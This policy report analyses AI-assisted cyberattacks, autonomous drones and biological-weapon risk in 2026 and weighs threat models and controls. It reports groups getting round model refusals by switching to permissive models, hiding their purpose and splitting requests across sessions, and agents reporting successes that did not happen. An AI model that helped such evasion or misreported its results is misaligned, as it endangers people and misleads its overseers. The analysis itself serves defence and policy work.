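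At least nine South Korean banks were reportedly targets in that period, though CrowdStrike has not confirmed how many of them this person attacked. Shinhan Bank said it lost the data of about 25,000 customers, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported a breach affecting 40,000 people. The FBI puts the total at about 67,000.

If CrowdStrike is right, one person with published software and a few model subscriptions broke into several financial companies within weeks. This is good evidence for the part of the states-only claim about small actors, but weaker evidence that AI has made skill unnecessary, because someone who wants a security researcher's CV may well have some training. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about a month, but the attacker could have used the model through its developer's hosted service, so the case doesn't show that publishing the weights made any difference.

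Extortion groups have also used ARTEX. Google's threat researchers and its incident-response company, Mandiant, have found it in break-ins since late August, some of them by these groups (@IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX* (2026)). Each investigation began after a victim called for help, so together they are weak evidence of how often such groups try and fail.

Several state-linked groups have adopted the same free program, ARTEX, even though they already had skilled staff and their own tools. In November Microsoft named six groups that had started using it (Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026)). Two are North Korean, and another is Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that had broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies by the end of 2024. Not all six work for a government. The Register, as cited by Infobae, describes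 one as a financially motivated group operating from Cambodia.

The large numbers in these reports can be misleading. In mid-October, for example, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state ran an automated password-guessing campaign against 327 accounts at eight organisations. Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failed logins, peaking at 2,900 a minute, and no successful ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026).

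The same group did much better with stolen credentials. It had compromised a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise and used the service's credentials to try to get into customers' Microsoft accounts. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) reports that the group tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer organisations. Most of these attempts failed too, but the group gained lasting, privileged access at what Microsoft called "many organizations" (it gave no number), sometimes within three hours of first targeting them.

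### Vapor Panda and its three totals

Another ARTEX campaign began on 17 October. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes it to a China-linked espionage group. The company has followed the group since 2021 and had never before seen it use AI for break-ins. Over 11 days, one ARTEX controller attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and 19 American organisations in fields such as defence, semiconductors and nuclear energy.

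News reports give three different totals for this campaign, and each one answers a different question:

| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| More than 200 | Every organisation the group attacked, whether or not it got in |
| About 140 | Confirmed compromises, plus targets where CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the group got in |
| Nine | Organisations where CrowdStrike confirmed what the group did after getting in |

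*China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) reports that 140 targets were compromised, based on what CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop. That is roughly 70 per cent of the targets, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). CrowdStrike has not said publicly how many of the 140 compromises are certain. At nine targets, it found that the group had installed a backdoor (a hidden way back in), scanned the network or tried passwords on other accounts.

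The group's success rate was about 70 per cent or under 5 per cent, depending on the count, and the true rate is probably somewhere between. The count of nine is probably too low, because CrowdStrike can see much more inside networks that it monitors or has permission to investigate than inside others. The count of 140 could be too high if some of the evidence comes from the agents' own records, since AI agents sometimes report successes that didn't happen. Getting into an organisation may also mean reaching only one unimportant web server. None of the three numbers shows how many foreign ministries lost secrets.

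The group had not worked at this pace before. Meyers told CyberScoop that a person typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Many of those commands failed, so the gain in completed work was smaller than the gain in speed. But the agents could work on many targets at once, and the operator only had to give instructions, in Chinese, at decision points. In Meyers's view, an already sophisticated group could now attack hundreds of organisations simultaneously.

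CrowdStrike and Microsoft both sell defences against such attacks. After the Vapor Panda campaign, CrowdStrike recommended installing a monitoring tool such as its own Falcon sensor, as The National Law Review (2026) notes. Microsoft's recommendations included a feature of its Defender product. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* moves from the threat to Google's security products within two paragraphs. These companies have the best view of the attacks, but they also have a reason to make them sound frightening, and outsiders usually can't examine the underlying logs.

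However, government agencies have independently reported the same trend. In November, CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to many incidents involving agent frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure (Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026)).

### What an intrusion costs

In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. AISI's tests of open-weight models put 100 million tokens on DeepSeek V4-Pro at $1.19, so a rough estimate of the bill is:

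14 × $1.19 ≈ $17

At the price of about $85 that AISI calculated for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the same number of tokens would have cost about $1,200.

The $17 covers only the tokens that the planning agents read. It leaves out the tokens they wrote, which usually cost more, and the tokens used by the agents that carried out the plans and by a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. AISI's price is also based on a different mix of tokens read and written, and perhaps on a different DeepSeek model. The group also had to pay for servers, staff, its backdoor and the intrusions that failed. However, it may not have paid a model company at all, because Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that the group may have run models on its own computers.

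Even if the real model bill was ten times higher, it would be less than a skilled intruder earns in a day. If all 200 targets had needed as many tokens as this one, the total would have been about $3,300 at the DeepSeek price and $240,000 at the Opus price. An intelligence agency could afford either, but a lone criminal could probably afford only the DeepSeek total, so cheap models help the smallest attackers most.

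Chip controls would have had little effect on an operation of this size. DeepSeek said in early 2025 that each of its eight-chip servers handled about 73,700 input tokens a second, including text already processed and stored. At that speed, one server would process 1.4 billion tokens in a little over five hours. A larger model would take longer but still need only a few rented chips.

Cost holds attackers back from using the strongest models. The Taiwanese security company TeamT5 had seen no incidents involving Kimi K3 by August 2026, and attributed this to the price of running it. Google's researchers wrote in September that the cost of premium models and powerful computers was among the main barriers to attackers' use of AI (Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026)).

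Some attackers use AI models at their victims' expense. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes intruders who ran up more than $100,000 of AI charges on a victim's account in one day. They resell much of this stolen access, which suggests that other criminals still value models they can't easily get legitimately.

### Which models the attackers chose

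Most of the misuse known by September 2026 involved closed models. Google reported that month that one Chinese espionage group had used Google's own Gemini to design an attack framework, and another had switched between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. Google disabled the first group's accounts while the group was still trying to build the framework. If attackers really prefer closed models, access restrictions could hinder more of them than the spread of open weights suggests.

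But misuse is also easiest to find in closed models. Google can read what people ask Gemini, whereas nobody is notified when a gang runs a downloaded model. The South Korean security company Genians found signs that the North Korean group Kimsuky had experimented with models on its own computers, but only from traces the group left elsewhere (Genians).

Ten ARTEX operators misconfigured their systems and left their databases open for anyone to read, which gave Check Point rare evidence from the attackers' side. The databases recorded which models the operators used. Chinese models dominated, and DeepSeek's Flash family appeared most often. Three of the ten operators had set up American models. The only refusals Check Point saw came from Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and the operator responded by switching to more permissive Chinese models.

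That safeguard worked, but the operator switched to a replacement and the attack continued. The switch may have hindered the operator if the replacement was less capable, but Check Point did not measure that. Ten careless operators are also a poor sample, since more competent ones presumably keep their databases closed.

Attackers can run DeepSeek's models themselves, since the weights are public, or buy cheap access to the ones the company hosts. Most reports don't say which they did. This matters for policy because DeepSeek could ban customers of its own service, and Beijing could require it to, but neither can do much about a copy on somebody else's computer.

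Many copies of downloadable AI models run outside any developer's view. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys published a survey of computers running Ollama, a popular program for using downloaded models. Over 293 days they found about 175,000 computers, in 130 countries, that anyone on the internet could reach. An attacker could use them without paying or registering. Nearly half had models set up to use other software as well as produce text, and at least 201 used standard instructions meant to remove a model's safeguards. Most of the computers probably belonged to hobbyists and small companies that had forgotten to close a connection, and the most common models were small ones that would be of little use in a serious break-in. The survey did not count attacks that used these computers.

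### The rise in autumn 2026

CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with a day or two left in the month. In a statement on 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the centre said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with resold access to other models.

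Part of the rise in such counts may come from better recognition. ARTEX leaves its own name in files and accounts, so once CrowdStrike and others had described it, other analysts could identify attacks that they might have attributed to an ordinary intruder a month earlier.

Figures from Japan avoid this problem, because victims there have to report serious data breaches whatever the cause. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than seven a day in the spring. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't show how many, and one compromised supplier can lead dozens of its customers to file reports.

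On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The FBI had issued an advisory on ARTEX in November.

The rise came soon after the release of ARTEX in July and GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. The evidence so far points more towards the ARTEX framework than GLM-5.3 as the cause, because the operators that Check Point observed mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models rather than the strongest open-weight model available. Flash models are built to be cheap and fast. If that is right, the lag between the best open-weight and closed models doesn't fully measure the danger. Attackers got more out of fairly modest models when they had better software, a kind of surprise that Toner had listed among the risks.

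### Old weaknesses and human direction

Attackers have mostly used AI to find and exploit familiar weaknesses faster. Microsoft said ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques. Vapor Panda got into a Greek government body using authentication keys that apparently nobody had changed since 2022 (Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026)). Another group used a framework named CyberStrikeAI in attacks on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, but it broke in by hand and brought in the AI agent about two weeks later.

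Mandiant wrote that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still came from basic human and organisational failures. The British centre said in November 2026 that good security practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. In October, Google researcher Rohit Nambiar attributed the activity in the company's latest report to "unsophisticated skids" (low-skilled attackers who rely on other people's tools) who were trying the tools to see what would happen.

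The agents also make mistakes. In one cryptocurrency campaign that Check Point examined, they exchanged 400,791 messages while pursuing 292 goals and reported 230 findings, but the operator earned nothing. The agents sometimes mistook ordinary server replies for proof that they had stolen money. In one of the intrusions that Google and Mandiant investigated, several agents seem to have overwritten each other's work, and in others ordinary security software stopped the agents from spreading through the network.

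For now, the tools also send bursts of requests at speeds no person could manage and touch almost everything they find, so defenders who are watching can spot them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects future versions to be stealthier. Defenders who spot an attack can't always stop it in time. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, points out that an alert may arrive within seconds, while the decision to take an important system offline can still take an hour. In one case found by Google and Mandiant, the attackers got from the first stolen account to deep access in only 15 minutes.

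People still chose the targets and set the goals in nearly all of these campaigns, though some did little else. Google said in September that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack, and Nambiar repeated this in October. By mid-November Google had found one operation that came close. Someone who wrote notes in Russian had built a system that turned newly published software fixes into attacks and launched them without further human involvement. This person was apparently interested in French media and education websites. Google now expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks between February and May 2027.

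These attacks give some support to the claim that controls are futile, because the attackers relied heavily on software and models that no American control covered. But they don't show that the attackers did as well as they would have with the best closed models. Those models can break into a hardened network in a test, while most of the autumn's known victims had left an easier way in. An organisation that changed its old keys, fixed known flaws and watched its logs would have escaped many of these attacks. Those precautions may not be enough once attackers have an open-weight model that matches GPT-6 Astra.

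## Attacks that still need materials: drones and biological weapons

The ARTEX attacks needed little besides software, stolen passwords and a few dollars' worth of computing. Many other attacks need something physical. An attack drone needs an airframe and usually an explosive, and a biological weapon needs dangerous biological material and somebody who can handle it. Even if the AI software were free to everyone, a government might prevent such attacks by controlling the other inputs, as long as they are scarce.

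### What AI adds to a drone

Operators steer most small attack drones by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. Defenders jam the radio link and the satellite signals that drones use to navigate. With AI on board, a drone can navigate without those signals and can follow or even choose a target without an operator.

In the simplest version, software steers the drone only on its final approach. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes the Molniya, a Russian foam and plywood drone that volunteers first built in garages and that is now mass-produced with state funding. The operator marks a target, and if the signal drops, the software keeps steering towards that moving, high-contrast shape. It doesn't classify the target, so it would follow a tractor just as it would a tank.

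The first Molniya reportedly cost about $300, and a version with better cameras and a satellite link costs about $5,000. The Lancet, a more sophisticated Russian drone with similar abilities, costs around $50,000. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 Lancets.

The V2U, another Russian drone, does more by itself. It carries a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer, and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available image-recognition model. Drones of this type that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other link to an operator. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

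The missing modem is good evidence of autonomy, since nobody could have been steering those drones. An incident in May 2025 is weaker evidence. Seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. But V2Us recovered that June and July still had mobile-network modems, so an operator might have been involved.

Claims about drone autonomy often go beyond the evidence. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) notes that Western experts questioned how automated the Lancet-3 was and whether it could recognise objects reliably. According to DroneXL (2026), the seller of the Bumblebee, a drone from a venture of former Google head Eric Schmidt, claims in a sales pamphlet that attacks with autonomous guidance score direct hits more than 70 per cent of the time.

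Drones can also avoid jamming without AI. Russia flies some drones on long fibre-optic cables, which carry the operator's commands without radio. The cable adds weight and shortens the flight, but a country that couldn't get AI hardware could still use one.

### Parts with ordinary customers

The software for these drones is easy to get. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian engineers build on open-source vision software to keep expendable drones cheap. Most of the hardware is also sold to civilians. Model-aircraft hobbyists buy the same kinds of motors and batteries, and robot makers buy the same cameras and small computers.

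Sanctions have not kept Western electronics out of Russian drones. Ukraine's military intelligence service publishes a database of foreign parts from Russian weapons, and CSIS found 705 drone parts in it that could support AI. American companies made about 57 per cent of the processors, 69 per cent of the memory units and 38 per cent of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent of all the parts. One of the parts was a Jetson Orin kit from a Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed drone that Russia now also builds.

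The sanctions did change how the parts travel. Direct exports from Western countries fell sharply after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, while shipments from China and Hong Kong rose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong for European goods, including German magnetic sensors, and to draft enquiries that hid the real customer. The manager's briefings called the third country a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction". Drone parts can take the same route, though the sensors weren't necessarily for drones.

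A count of parts from wrecked drones can't show how many drones Russia failed to build because it lacked parts. Sanctions seem to have hurt some complicated programmes. Kronshtadt, which makes large long-range drones, relied on foreign components, and by August 2025 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy. It also had debts, lawsuits and an investor who had pulled out, so sanctions were only one cause. The designers of the Molniya drone reduced their exposure to sanctions by choosing parts too common to restrict.

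Sanctioned countries also supply each other. Iran gave Russia the Shahed drones and the expertise to build them, and reports in 2026 indicated that Iran had used Russian-made versions against the United Arab Emirates.

Drone parts are harder to control than nuclear material because they have many lawful uses and are easy to replace. Hardly anyone has a lawful reason to buy plutonium, so any unapproved sale is suspicious. A shop that sells fifty small computers has no reason to think the buyer is building weapons, and if it did refuse, the buyer could go to another shop or use a slower model. The size of the shipments doesn't explain the difference. If each of the 2,200 Molniya-2 drones launched in September 2025 carried a 200-gram computer board, the boards would weigh 440 kilograms in total, 55 times the 8 kilograms of plutonium that inspectors treat as enough for a bomb.

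These parts clearly meet only one of the five conditions for control, which is that a buyer can't copy them for free. That limits how many drones a shipment can equip, but the limit is weak because so many companies sell the parts.

### Explosives and non-state groups

Explosives are easier to control than drone parts because they have far fewer ordinary buyers. A request for explosives might lead to a police visit, while an order for drone parts will probably attract no attention. Most countries license the companies that make, store and use explosives. A 1991 treaty requires manufacturers to add a chemical marker to plastic explosives so that detectors can find them. The European Union restricts sales to the public of some chemicals that could be used to make explosives, and requires sellers to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

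These controls work best in peacetime. In a war zone, a group can salvage explosives from old shells, and a group that holds territory can set up workshops to make its own. Islamic State made munitions on a large scale in Iraq and Syria. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) also describes it as the first terrorist group to use drones widely. The Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham built its own drone factories, which used 3D printers to make some components, and its drones helped it overthrow the Assad government in December 2024. In Myanmar, the Chin National Army adds anti-jamming technology to shop-bought drones.

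These groups show that people without a state's resources can assemble drones in large numbers. But they were fighting wars, so they are weak evidence of what a small cell could do in a peaceful city.

Small teams also appear able to develop guidance software with help from AI. Anthropic found a group in Russia, probably freelancers, that had used Claude since mid-May 2026 to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. The group designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. It trained the target recognition on a rented graphics processor, using combat footage copied from the internet. The work had reached simulations and tests on real circuit boards when Anthropic banned the accounts. Anthropic couldn't verify the group's claim that it had government funding.

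Another group, based in northern Yemen, used Claude in place of human software engineers on three missile programmes. One was a guided rocket with a flight computer comparable to a phone's. Claude's safeguards blocked many requests, but the group hid the purpose of its work and split it across sessions. The group test-fired the rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong.

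Anthropic banned this group too, but the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude. The ban may have slowed its programming, but part of its remaining difficulty was building a rocket that flies properly, which no model can do for it.

### What stands between a novice and a biological weapon

Making a biological weapon takes information, materials and practised skill. A person has to know what to make and which steps to take, and has to get equipment and biological samples. They also need "tacit knowledge", the skill that people learn by doing the work and that written instructions rarely convey. An AI model can supply information and coach someone learning a skill, but it can't supply biological samples.

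Experts disagree about how much protection the need for skill provides. Olvera points out in *Tacit Knowledge* that researchers published instructions for most of the relevant techniques long ago, but that biologists learn to carry them out by failing repeatedly under a mentor. Even moving small amounts of liquid accurately can take a student more than fifty attempts.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, replies that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. It argues that the field relies too much on attackers' inexperience.

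Both sides could be right, because a skill that takes months to learn will stop an impulsive attacker but may not stop a patient one. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons and failed, despite having money and trained scientists. In any case, governments can't restrict skill, because they can't stop people from practising basic laboratory work.

### How much models help novices

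AI models help novices a lot on written biology tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, with novices who had only the internet. After statistical adjustment, access to LLMs raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent.

One of the tests covers how to fix failed virology experiments. Novices scored about 28 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it, while experts averaged 22 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent by themselves, about twice as much as the novices with AI, so part of the difficulty lay in asking the models the right questions and recognising good answers.

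The best evidence from a real laboratory is a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on tasks that modelled the production of a virus, using a harmless stand-in. All of them had internet access, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

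Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Because so few people succeeded, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it.

The groups differed more clearly in partial progress. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. On the basic task of growing cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range of their estimate included no benefit. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

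This trial is a poor guide to what novices could do with the models of late 2026. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that before the trial began, a leading model had beaten 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Even so, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models in the trial often gave bad advice, such as recommending the wrong materials. Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often. Some participants may therefore have failed because of wrong information, a problem that better models can fix.

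Models still have trouble deciding what to do next in a research project. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real points in drug-discovery and genomics projects and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. This score may slightly understate their ability, because a different choice might sometimes have been reasonable too. One-sentence hints helped, which suggests that the models often had the knowledge but didn't see that it was relevant.

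The trial also left out the material barriers. Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of supplies, whereas an attacker would have to get these without arousing suspicion. But the participants had only eight weeks and no experienced colleague, and an attacker might have more time and help.

### Misuse by trained scientists

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could help develop biological weapons. The users were working scientists, several with links to state institutions, and Anthropic did not assert that any of them intended harm. Research on how a virus becomes more dangerous can also help people develop vaccines.

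In the first case, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform serving dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the network behind them. The operator returned within days and changed the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. The ARTEX user whom Claude refused also switched models.

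In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about a similar project. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to its weakest models, which the company judged had given mostly clerical help. In a third case, the filters did not block the request, and Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. Two other researchers worked on toxins with little interference from the filters, because Anthropic had designed them mainly to keep novices away from known weapons.

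Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not think Claude has brought a biological attack closer. It concludes that filters can't detect intent in this kind of research, so developers should reserve their models' strongest biological abilities for vetted users.

These scientists were very different from the novices in the laboratory trial. Several already had access to laboratories, and some probably had the biological material too, so the model mainly saved them time. CBS News notes that Anthropic could see this partly because Claude is a closed model.

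### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA from companies that make it to specification. These companies can check who is buying and compare each order with known dangerous sequences, and many already do so voluntarily. Dr. Web's *KI-Chefs fordern Gesetz gegen Biowaffen* reports that members of the industry's screening consortium have about 80 per cent of the world's synthesis capacity.

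On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires screening of DNA orders in part of the American market. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

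The policy also covers new benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. They must not run any job that a government-tested screening system hasn't authorised, except during limited offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The largest gap is that private laboratories, companies and individuals without federal funding can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. A future administration could also change the policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about orders below the length limit and orders split among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules don't cover machines already in use, and that people can alter organisms without ordering DNA.

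AI may weaken the screening itself. A team led by Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, used freely available AI tools to rewrite 72 toxins into more than 70,000 variants. Screening programs missed many of them, and an update caught only some of those missed. The study was a computer exercise, and many of the variants might not have worked as toxins. Even so, screening clearly has to predict what unfamiliar sequences would do, as well as look for close matches to known ones. The Scientist argues that governments should make screening compulsory and improve the technology.

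Compulsory screening has unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists in asking Congress to require it, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. A bipartisan U.S. Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would have the Commerce Department write the rules. NTI reports that major American DNA companies also want a law covering the whole market, because firms that screen currently compete with firms that don't.

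American rules could also have some effect abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers. AI companies need American chips, but someone who wants unscreened DNA needs only one willing supplier anywhere, so they could still get it if adoption were only partial.

### Ranking attacks by what remains scarce

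Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, argue that a system modelled on nuclear verification can't govern models that anyone can download. They propose taxing AI products according to how much each could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. A tax might discourage developers from publishing such models, but it wouldn't affect copies already in circulation. Controls on materials avoid this problem because they work the same way whichever model an attacker uses.

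How much those controls can achieve depends on the attack:

| Attack | What stays scarce if the software is free | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | Fissile material | A few governments |
| Biological weapon | Dangerous samples, some made-to-order DNA and practised skill | Laboratories and DNA suppliers, but nobody can withhold skill |
| Drone with an explosive | Explosives | Licensed makers and sellers, except where groups can salvage or make them |
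| Cyberattack | Very little, unless the operation is huge | Chip suppliers and hosting companies, for huge operations only |

The more an attack depends on a scarce physical input, the better controls can work. Biological weapons rank second to nuclear weapons on this measure, but the gap is wide. Living material, unlike plutonium, can reproduce, so a single mistake by a supplier can do lasting damage. Controls therefore have to stop an attacker from getting even one sample. If benchtop synthesisers without screening became common, controls would be less effective and biological weapons would rank lower.

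The order of biological weapons and drones is also less certain than the top and bottom of the table. An armed drone is much easier to put together in a war zone than in a peaceful country with strict explosives laws, where it might be harder than the drone parts alone suggest. The ranking does not measure how much harm each attack would do.

Controls on DNA and explosives can stop an individual or a small group, but they have little effect on a state that already has military laboratories and munitions factories. Controls on chips, by contrast, mainly limit states.

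Small cyberattackers escape both kinds of control, because everything they still need to buy also has millions of ordinary customers.

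## Threat models that include criminals, small groups and individuals

A threat model describes who might attack, with what means and motives, and against which targets. Defenders need one because they can't guard everything against everyone. Controls don't keep small cyberattacks out of reach of gangs and individuals, so many organisations now have to plan for attackers they used to ignore.

### Capability, intent and opportunity

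Security planners usually break a threat into three parts: capability (what an attacker is able to do), intent (what the attacker wants to do) and opportunity (a weakness the attacker can reach). An attack needs all three. A skilled intruder who has no wish to harm a hospital is no threat to it. An angry former patient who can't program is no threat either, but could become one once software can do the programming.

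Almost no one had the capability to build nuclear weapons. A group without fissile material could not make a bomb however much it wanted one, so planners could concentrate on a few governments and study each one's factories, motives and fears. Even precautions against nuclear terrorism mostly involved guarding states' fissile material. Opportunity hardly mattered, because repairing a city's weaknesses would not let it withstand a bomb.

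Lack of capability prevents far fewer people from carrying out an ordinary cyberattack, and that number falls each year. Planners therefore have to consider how many of the people who could attack would want to. Opportunity also matters more, because defenders can remove it by fixing security flaws.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) divides an attacker's means into six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An AI model can supply some of the skill and knowledge, and an agent framework can do some of a team's work, but the attacker still needs time and somewhere to run the software.

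Zhang criticizes AI developers for often testing whether a model is dangerous without specifying who would use it. A model that is no help to a state laboratory might help a student a lot. Zhang proposes that developers describe the assumed attacker before they run a test, much as medical researchers publish an analysis plan before a trial. The six attributes cover only the attacker's means, so a full threat model would also need the attacker's motive and target.

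### A worked example

One way to compare attackers is to estimate how many attacks of each kind will succeed in a year:

Expected successful attacks = actors × share willing × attempts each × chance of success

"Actors" here means everyone able to make a serious attempt. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly breaks down catastrophic terrorism into attempt rate, success rate and severity. The first three inputs in the formula above together give the attempt rate.

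All the numbers in this table are invented. They describe cyberattacks on one country's organisations, before and after AI reduces the cost and skill an attack requires.

| Attacker | Period | Actors | Share willing | Attempts each | Chance of success | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State groups | Before | 20 | 50% | 10 | 50% | 50 |
| State groups | After | 20 | 50% | 30 | 60% | 180 |
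| Criminal gangs | Before | 200 | 50% | 20 | 10% | 200 |
| Criminal gangs | After | 600 | 50% | 60 | 10% | 1,800 |
| Lone individuals | Before | 10,000 | 1% | 2 | 2% | 4 |
| Lone individuals | After | 500,000 | 1% | 5 | 4% | 1,000 |

The total number of attacks rises from 254 to 2,980. Attacks by individuals increase 250-fold, mainly because fifty times as many people are able to attack. Gangs account for most of the additional attacks because the number of gangs triples and each tries three times as often. State groups already had the skill, so their attacks increase by the smallest proportion.

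If the attack needed fissile material, the number of able individuals would be zero, and so would the result, whatever the other inputs were.

The number of successful attacks by individuals depends heavily on the share of able people who are willing to attack. The table is based on the assumption that the 490,000 newly able people are as willing as the original 10,000. But people who made the effort to learn hacking may well have been keener to attack than those who now need only a download. If only 0.1 per cent of the newcomers are willing, individuals carry out 118 successful attacks instead of 1,000. This share is hard to measure because people who could attack but never do leave no record.

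A count of attacks also does not measure severity. Suppose a successful state attack causes $10 million of damage on average, a gang's $1 million and an individual's $100,000. States then cause 71 per cent of the damage before the change and 49 per cent after it. Individuals carry out a third of the successful attacks after the change but cause less than 3 per cent of the damage. On these assumptions, a government that planned only for states would have planned for the attacks that caused most of the damage before the change, but would miss those that cause about half of it after it.

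A chip shortage that kept each state group at ten attempts would prevent only 4 per cent of the later attacks but 32 per cent of the damage. An access restriction that halved the number of individuals able to attack would prevent 17 per cent of the attacks and about 1 per cent of the damage. Better defences that halved every attacker's chance of success would halve both the number of attacks and the damage.

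That last gain could disappear if attackers tried twice as often, which is easy when an attempt costs a few dollars. Against attackers who can keep trying, defenders therefore benefit more from closing a route completely, such as by disconnecting a system that doesn't need the internet, than from making each attempt less likely to succeed.

### More suspects and weaker deterrence

When hacking took years to learn, the police could focus on the fairly small number of people who had learned it. If AI gives far more people that ability, the group will include many more who will never attack anyone, and a newcomer may have no criminal record or known associates.

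Deterrence depends on identifying the attacker. Someone who weighs the risks will hold back if:

chance of being identified × penalty > expected gain

If the chance of being identified falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the penalty has to be ten times as large to have the same deterrent effect. Legislators can raise penalties, but a longer sentence does little to deter someone who expects never to face a court.

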